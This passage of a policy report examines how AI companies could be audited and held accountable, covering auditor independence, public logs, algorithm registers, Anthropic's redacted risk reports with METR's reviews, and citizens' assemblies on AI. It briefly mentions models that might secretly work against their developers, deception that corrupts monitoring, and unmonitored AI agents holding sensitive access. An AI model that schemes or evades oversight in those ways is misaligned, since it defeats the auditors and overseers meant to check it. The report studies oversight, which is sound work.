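| 3 | Years, with continuous access to the whole company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Constant checks that assume the company may cheat | Deliberate deception, including hidden projects | New methods of evasion; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |

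Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. An agreement between the United States and China might require level 4, so the assurance Landemore and Tang hope for depends on methods that do not yet exist.

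### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Amodei and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded by signing AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They say evaluators should control what they publish, subject to short delays for narrow redactions. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board and keep their funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. Companies should admit several evaluating organisations and let them disagree in public.

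OpenAI took its first step on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the needs of each study. METR will set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

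Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms give readers a warning when evidence is missing, which is more than most outside assessments have offered. The work resembles a level 2 audit in depth, but it covers only selected parts of the company.

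The companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to look for a lenient one, and auditors who want its business next year have a reason to be lenient. But even if every auditor is honest and equally strict, a company can improve its chances of getting an unsafe model approved by trying several. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of detecting that a model is unsafe. A company with one auditor has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe model approved. If it can quietly try five auditors who work independently and publish only the best report, the chance that at least one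 approves the model is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

The simplest remedy for quiet shopping is to make companies disclose every auditor they hire before the audit starts. A public ledger would suit this well, because people could spot a missing report as easily as a missing test result. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to companies for high-stakes audits. Random assignment would bring the chance of approval in the example back to 20%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry.

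The way auditors are paid is harder to fix. California's law forbids fees that depend on an audit's result but lets the company pay the auditor directly, so the auditor can still lose the next contract by being strict. Anthropic's suggestion of a common industry fund would reduce that risk, provided the companies did not control how the fund was spent. Khan questions whether the United States needs a private market at all. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself, and no developer could switch to a more lenient auditor. The government would then have to hire the specialists that a private market was supposed to supply.

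## Does a public record show what matters?

A public record can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true or complete. Advocates of public ledgers reply that people behave differently when their claims are on record, because a claim they can't change is easier to disprove later. They can cite one very large system in which this has worked.

### How public logs caught bad certificates

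A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can vouch for any website, so one careless authority puts users of every website at risk. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for google.com. Somebody used that certificate to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public, who learned of it at the end of August after an Iranian user asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

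Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never ordered. The logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but an attacker must either log it, where the owner may notice it, or use an unlogged certificate that browsers will reject.

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had not ordered. Symantec, one of the world's largest certificate authorities, had issued it and said that its staff had made it as a test and that there were 23 like it. Google searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and admitted to another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones, more than 100 times its first count. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find another batch.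 By October 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system, and Symantec had sold its certificate business.

Since 2018, Chrome has refused newly issued certificates that lack proof of logging. Apple began to do the same later that year, and Firefox followed in 2025.

Few of the conditions behind this success hold for AI.

| What makes the website logs work | Does AI have it? |
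|---|---|
| Browsers reject certificates that are not in the logs | Only in a few closed systems, such as Apple's |
| Entries are short and uniform, so software can check them | For model fingerprints, but not for safety policies or test reports |
| An outsider knows whether an entry is false | Rarely; usually only the company and its auditors know |
| That outsider has a reason to look | Sometimes, as with a rival or an injured customer |
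| Someone can shut out an authority that cheats | A government could, or large customers acting together |

The lack of an informed outsider is probably the hardest gap to fill. Google could tell that Symantec's certificate was wrong without investigating, because it knew which certificates it had ordered. If an AI company logs that its new model scored below the danger level on a test, hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether that is true, though an auditor who ran the same test could. A log would therefore be more useful if auditors entered their own results, so that readers could see when an auditor and a company disagreed.

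Certificate Transparency is also only partly distributed. Anyone could search the logs, but only the few companies that make browsers could end Symantec's business. Google owned the website in question and could act because it also made the most popular browser.

### Apple's log of its AI servers

Apple already runs a log of this kind for AI. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to Apple servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that these servers use personal data only to answer the request and do not keep it afterwards.

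Apple records a hash of every version of the servers' software in an append-only log. A chip in each server signs a statement of which software the server is running. The iPhone checks the statement against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, lets researchers run it on their own computers, and offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

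Here the iPhone does the browser's job. If Apple secretly made a version of the software that copied one customer's requests, that customer's phone would refuse to send it anything unless Apple also logged that version. Researchers could then ask to see what the new entry was. This is a much stronger assurance than a privacy policy.

Private Cloud Compute still depends heavily on Apple, which makes the phone, designs the chip, writes the software and runs the log. An outside observer monitors Apple's checks on the hardware, but customers cannot inspect the hardware themselves. Apple has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to examine the rest in compiled form, which is slower. A flaw could also cause harm before researchers receive the software.

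The log also covers only which software handles a request. A chip can measure that, but not whether a model gives sound medical advice or would help someone build a weapon.

### Honest entries that are wrong

A log offers even less protection against an honest mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had left its biological weapons filters off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure. Anthropic then had to revise the more favourable assessment of the risk it had published in February.

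If Anthropic had put the February verdict in a public ledger, the verdict would still have been wrong, even with every hash matching. The ledger would have preserved the original wording, so people could see how far the company had changed its mind, but it could not have shown that the filters were off.

Reilly thinks the most likely failure of an AI register is that people will read too much into it, so software that checks entries should avoid words such as "compliant", "approved" and "safe". Reilly's example is the risk class field, which records how the operator classified a system and may differ from how risky the system is. Similarly, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that an entry stating that a certain model gave a certain answer does not by itself prove that the model ran.

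The best way to make a public record show what matters is to record claims that outsiders can retest, as Mushkani proposes for repairs that the public has asked for. This works less well for dangerous abilities than for behaviour that users can see, because a public test of whether a system can help with biological weapons would itself be dangerous.

Outsiders could sometimes test a safeguard without seeing how it works. If filters were off for 1% of a company's traffic and an auditor sent 300 harmless requests that the filters should block, the chance that at least one would get through would be about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). But the auditor would have to send requests through every channel, including those that only staff and contractors use. Testing only the public product would not have revealed Anthropic's gap.

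### What registers leave out

Governments have tried public registers of algorithms for several years, so there is some evidence of what such registers omit. The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, and by late 2025 it listed more than 1,000 algorithms used by public bodies. But when the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations in October 2024 what AI they used, only 5% of the 433 systems they reported were in the register. Some of the missing systems were experiments or did not need an entry, but anyone relying on the register would still not have known about them.

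Britain has had a similar scheme since 2021, and central government departments have had to take part since February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, though departments have added more since. The scheme exempts some sensitive uses, including those where publication would harm national security, so the public record is likely to have the fewest entries in areas where the state has the most power.

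The EU's AI Act creates a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The police and border authorities will register theirs in a section that the public cannot see. Companies were due to start registering in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until as late as December 2027. It also proposed that companies no longer have to register systems in the Act's listed areas that they themselves judge not to be high-risk, which would leave outsiders unable to check those judgments.

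None of these three registers covers how an AI company builds and tests a frontier model, but they do show that a duty to publish produces a partial record unless somebody checks for what is missing. The Dutch auditors found the gap because they had the power to question each organisation, which readers of the register did not.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tested a stronger duty on private companies. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

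In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so, and they do not have to publish or explain the decision. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, because they give its output different weight. An employer with no report on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have hidden an embarrassing audit. The study uses the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law does not cover.

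The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. They compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers treat as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law does not require any particular ratio, but publishing a low one could help applicants sue.

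Staying silent could easily cost an employer less than publishing a bad audit. The law sets fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Suppose that publishing a bad audit carries a 20% chance of a discrimination case costing $5 million. The expected cost is $1 million, so the employer does better to stay silent even if it is certain to pay the maximum fine. In practice, a fine was far from certain, because the city relied on complaints to enforce the law and the researchers knew of none.

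In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, while the city's own inspectors had found one. The audit covered the law's first two years. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

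The review suggests that better enforcement would have helped, but the 17 cases were only possible violations, so the problem of null compliance remains. A law for AI companies could avoid much of this problem by defining its scope with facts that outsiders can check. Frontier model releases are public, so a missing entry would be easy to notice. Models that a company uses only internally are much harder to track, and they may be its most capable.

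### What Anthropic's public report left out

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than the law requires of most companies. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, disclosed, among other things, an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz discusses both in *Anthropic Risk Report*. No outsider could have found these by studying the company's products. The strongest argument for publication is that a company that expects to publish regularly has to look for its own failures and will sometimes report them.

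Anthropic left some material in its internal Risk Report out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. The withheld material included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI systems look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

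A reader could have checked every sentence of the public report and still come away with too favourable a view, because of what Anthropic had chosen to publish. Cryptographic proof would not have helped, since Anthropic had not altered anything after publication. Readers learned of the difference only because METR had seen both versions and said so.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. They also describe the review as fairly light. They worked only from the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised evaluators.

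A second review, published in November, had deeper access and more redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

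The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the line. Someone deciding whether to press for a slowdown would have wanted to know that.

### Secrets worth keeping

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it isn't a bad one. People who want AI development to slow down have no reason to want every company to learn the fastest method. There is also reason to withhold details that would help someone make a weapon or evade a safeguard.

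Even a log of hashes can reveal confidential information. Reilly notes that readers who saw a burst of entries taking systems out of service would know something had gone wrong before the operator was ready to explain it. The number of entries also shows how many systems a company runs. Reilly suggests adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule and giving them all the same set of fields. This hides the pattern but delays the record, and delaying incident reports for long would defeat their purpose.

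METR partly addresses the problem of redaction by briefly stating at the top of a review whether the missing material matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opened by stating that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where noted in the text. Such a statement lets readers tell harmless redactions from serious ones, as long as they trust METR. In the November review, METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

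A ledger could reduce that reliance over time. Anthropic could have logged a commitment to the full version on the day it published the redacted report. If it opened the commitment two years later, when the details had lost their commercial value, anyone could compare the two versions and judge whether METR had described the difference fairly. The company would know from the start to expect this comparison. However, somebody would have to make the company open the commitment, and some material on weapons could never safely become public.

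Reviewers also need to keep old versions of their own reviews. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Readers could therefore see what had changed without any special technology.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but an append-only log never deletes anything. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the EU's data protection authorities warned that technical difficulty does not excuse anyone from the duty to erase data, and advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with data protection rules.

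Reilly would log only a salted commitment and later destroy the data and the salt, but admits that this method has limits. Anyone who received the data before the erasure still has it, and only a contract can make them delete it. If a copy of the salt survives, someone could also use it to confirm a guess at a short value, such as a name. Reilly believes no jurisdiction has settled whether the leftover commitment counts as personal data. A court could decide that it doesn't, since nobody can turn it back into a name, but an operator could not rely on that.

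For AI companies, the conflict mainly concerns the victims of incidents and the employees who make decisions, because most of the facts worth recording are about models and tests. Reilly's draft forbids any record of who the victims are, even as a commitment, and names the role responsible for a system instead of the person. That protects employees, but it leaves out the names that investigators would look for in the audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues. A company could meet both aims by logging the role publicly and keeping the name in an internal file that a regulator could demand. European law already allows organisations to keep data that they need for a legal obligation or a legal claim, so a statute requiring such a file would probably resolve the conflict.

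### Entries that nobody reads

Public records deter wrongdoing only if somebody is likely to read them. Even Certificate Transparency has failed to ensure this. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the American network company Cloudflare and that millions of people use to look up websites. Cloudflare had not asked for them. Fina said they were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

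The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which offers customers a log-monitoring service, did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. It admitted that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, and that it received too many alerts about its other sites to review them all. If a specialist company can overlook false entries about its own property for well over a year, readers could easily overlook a misleading sentence in an AI company's safety policy.

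Software can help where the entries are uniform. It could raise an alarm whenever a company changed a model without logging a new test, or let a promised report fall overdue. AI models could also compare each new version of a policy with the last and flag weaker wording. Neither method would show whether a test had been any good. Judging that takes a paid expert, and the work would mostly benefit members of the public, none of whom has enough at stake to pay for it. Governments, foundations or insurers would probably have to pay instead. New York left the checking to job applicants, few of whom can challenge an employer they hope will hire them.

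### Who would control a blockchain ledger

Somebody also has to set a ledger's rules, such as who may add entries and what those entries must contain. Some blockchain projects leave this to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a community that makes decisions by voting and often carries them out through smart contracts. Members usually have one vote per token. Because the tokens are for sale, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls the system inherently plutocratic.

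The votes are very concentrated. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchains, looked at ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Most small holders do not vote, which gives large holders even more influence.

In July 2024, a vote at Compound, a lending service run by a DAO, showed how token voting can go wrong. A group of investors proposed that Compound move tokens worth about $24 million into a fund the group had set up. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The winning votes came from less than 7% of Compound's 10 million tokens, a share worth roughly $33 million at the time. The group gave up the plan after other members objected and negotiated a compromise. A leading AI company could easily afford to spend $33 million to control the body that decides what it has to disclose.

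DAOs have tried to reduce the power of large holders by making votes proportional to the square root of a member's tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens then gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if that person splits the tokens equally among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The method works only if the DAO can tell that all 100 accounts belong to one person. That requires identity checks, which many blockchain users oppose. World, co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, is one of the best-known systems for proving that an account belongs to a unique person. A ledger that used World to oversee OpenAI would therefore depend on a project Altman helped start.

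Many DAOs also let a small council overturn votes that look fraudulent. Such a council might have protected Compound, but members would then have to trust it much as they would trust the operator of an ordinary log. An ordinary log has the advantage that people can expose tampering without having to win a vote.

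## What citizens' deliberations on AI have achieved

Since 2023, AI companies and public bodies have asked thousands of ordinary people how AI should behave and who should control it. How much these exercises have achieved depends on whether participants reached informed judgements that would last, and whether anyone with power acted on them. So far, the exercises with the least discussion have had the clearest effect on AI models, while those that gave people more time to learn and argue have mostly produced advice.

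### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what constitution the American public would write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and each could add statements after voting 30 times. Moderators removed duplicates, abuse and proposals that could not be carried out through a constitution, leaving 275 statements.

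Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Instead of simply keeping the most popular statements, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. For example, if group A contains 65% of the participants and group B the other 35%, a statement supported by 86% of each group has the same overall support as one supported by everyone in A but only 60% of B. The first scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, and the second scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution.

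*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects large groups from being outvoted much more than it protects small ones. If 2% of the participants, all in group B, opposed a statement that 90% of everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.76 and pass.

Participants had little chance to become better informed. They read instructions and voted on one another's statements, but did not question experts or talk to each other. The researchers also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. At the time, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

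About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

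Anthropic adopted a small part of the result in March 2024, when it added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind the values the company wants Claude to hold. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks Anthropic staff and outside reviewers. Anthropic says that it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but does not mention any public deliberation. The 2023 experiment established that a company can train a working model on rules from the public, but it did not give the public a lasting part in writing them.

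In March 2026 Anthropic published the results of a much larger consultation, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Anthropic also did not ask them to agree on rules.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

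In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. Inclusive.AI, the project that let underserved groups vote on AI questions, was one of the winners. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding. The winners mostly produced tools and methods, and in early 2024 OpenAI set up a small team to build on them.

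OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries for its own study, *Collective alignment* (2025). Each participant read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

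The 80% figure may make the Model Spec look more popular than it is. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so where the Spec was vague, the model may have ranked according to what people usually like. OpenAI also chose the prompts and admitted only people who could read English.

The survey led to changes in the Model Spec. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They took into account dangers that the participants had not had to consider, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a mass scale. OpenAI accepts that this was a weakness of the survey's design, because participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. Someone might approve of a chatbot writing erotica, for example, but reconsider when asked how to keep children from accessing it. OpenAI also did not check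 with the participants that its proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's ways of keeping people in control of AI. But OpenAI has revised the Model Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, so outsiders would have to compare successive versions to find out which of the public's changes have survived.

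### Meta's Community Forums

Meta gave its participants much more help in forming a view. Its forums use Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. A control group answers the same surveys without taking part, so organisers can tell whether the event changed people's minds or opinion was shifting anyway.

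In October 2023 Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. They met by video in 166 small groups moderated by AI software and discussed questions such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations, seem human or be available for romantic relationships. The views of people who used AI and people who did not moved closer together. Siu, who helps run the forums, reports that participants have been open to many uses of chatbots as long as users are properly informed.

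The share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, which is a net change of about 18 people.

The surveys and control groups make this better evidence of informed judgement than either OpenAI's rankings or Anthropic's votes. They do not establish that the new opinions lasted, which would require another survey months later. The best evidence on whether such effects last comes from outside AI. About 500 American voters took part in a Deliberative Poll in 2019, and a year later Fishkin, Siu and others found that the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted.

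Evidence that the forum changed what Meta did is harder to find. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as a complement to advice from experts and others. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta then removed the passage. It had asked 1,545 people about chatbots and romance nearly two years earlier, but its staff were still writing the rules that applied, and the public learned of them from a leak.

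Rose (2026), who worked at Meta when it set up the forums with Stanford, recalls in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that people saw many early public consultations on AI as "nice to have", which made them easy to keep separate from important decisions. Rose still supports such consultations and thinks public anger about AI now gives companies a commercial reason to take them more seriously. Siu also believes that voluntary experiments are not enough. The Stanford lab has since recruited Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash for a joint forum on AI agents. This might make it harder for one company to quietly ignore the results, though none has to follow them.

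### Assemblies and consultations run by public bodies

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is one of the fullest accounts of a citizens' assembly on AI. The centre, part of a public university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 for four days over two weekends. The participants spent much of the first weekend learning about AI from specialists and two members of parliament, and the second choosing five issues and drafting proposals.

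The 40 members agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically, and a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for work made by humans, perhaps backed by a signature on a blockchain. Other proposals were much vaguer, such as strengthening research on AI. The members rated the organisers' neutrality highly, giving the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11.

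No public authority had promised to answer these proposals. The EPFL AI Center calls them a working basis for academic and political discussion. The Swiss parliament could take up any of them or ignore them all without giving a reason.

California's consultation had the advantage that the government itself ran it. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom invited every Californian to use Engaged California, the state's online deliberation programme, to answer questions about AI and work. More than 2,700 people took part in surveys and live discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The state published its report on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting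 rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

Newsom's office says the recommendations "will help guide" policy, and lists several AI laws they will add to. Newsom signed one of these, SB 813 on independent verification organisations, on 9 September, more than a month before the report appeared. The report may still influence later laws. Its influence would be easier to judge if the state published a reply to each recommendation, with a reason for every one it rejected.

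Local efforts include the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, in Washington State, and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, which Rose describes as attempts to channel public concern into policy. Rose presents them as signs of growing interest, not as proof that officials have changed a decision.

### What France did with 149 proposals

The AI exercises are too recent for there to be a full record of what became of their proposals, but such a record exists for the French climate convention. In October 2019 the French government convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to find fair ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They met for seven sessions over about nine months and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

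Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament then altered or dropped many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes.

In spring 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged, more than a third as altered and just over half as dropped. A later study by researchers at the London School of Economics and elsewhere, which followed the proposals for longer, found that France had carried out about a fifth in full and about half in part or by other means. The two counts differ partly because people disagree about how much of a proposal has to survive for it to count as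 adopted. For example, a supporter of the two-and-a-half-hour limit could call the flight proposal a partial success, while a member who wanted four hours could call it a defeat. The members met again in early 2021 and gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Even by the stricter count, the convention changed national law, which no deliberation on AI has clearly done. It had advantages that the Swiss AI assembly lacked, including a precise task, lawyers to help with the drafting and a president who had staked his reputation on the result. His promise made each departure from the proposals visible and politically awkward, although it did not bind parliament.

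### Why an assembly is not a poll

Critics often ask how 40 or 150 people can speak for millions. If organisers drew members entirely at random, they could calculate how far the group's opinions were likely to be from the population's. For a question that splits opinion evenly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people. The chance that a minority making up 2% of the population has nobody in the group is 0.98^n.

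| People drawn at random | Margin of error | Chance that a 2% minority is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 82% |
| 40 | 15 points | 45% |
| 150 | 8 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | Almost zero |

If 24 members of a random assembly of 40, or 60%, vote for a tax on AI companies, support in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The vote therefore does not show that most people would agree. Organisers need four times as many people to halve the margin of error. Quotas make an assembly more representative only on the traits they cover.

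A larger event only partly solves this problem. A forum of 1,545 people would include about 31 members of a 2% minority, enough to show up in its surveys. But if participants talk in random groups of ten, about 82% of the groups will have no member of that minority, so the people in them won't hear one speak.

Defenders of assemblies reply that the aim is to find out which arguments and compromises people accept once they have studied a question, not to measure public opinion. A jury's authority similarly comes from hearing the evidence and deciding by fair rules, rather than from how precisely 12 people represent the public. Defenders therefore care more about including a wide range of views than about matching the exact share of the public that holds each one.

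This defence works for proposals and reasons, which people can assess on their merits whoever thought of them. But organisers would need to put the proposals to a large survey or a referendum before claiming that "the public" wants whatever 60% of an assembly voted for. The missing minority also remains a problem by the defenders' own standard, because an argument cannot influence the result if nobody in the room makes it.

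### Who declines, and who does the briefing

The margin of error also assumes that everyone invited takes part, which almost never happens. The EPFL AI Center wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, and 734 answered its questionnaire. Of these, 177 (2.5% of the people invited) were willing to spend four days in an assembly.

| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
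| With a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers' weighted lottery corrected the surplus of graduates and some of the shortage of people on the political right. It could not make up for the 6,266 people who never replied. The centre suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI, and those people may have different views about it.

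People who do not reply to a survey can skew its results more than a small sample does. In the survey, 47% of respondents said they were familiar with AI. A random sample of 734 people would have a margin of error of less than 4 points. But suppose only 35% of those who did not reply were familiar with AI. The true figure for everyone invited would then be about 36%, 11 points lower.

Self-selection is stronger still in California. People had to hear of the consultation and choose to answer, and the state picked the members of its discussion groups by lottery from those who had expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The state wanted the groups to reflect its workforce, but the lottery could not select workers who had never heard of the programme.

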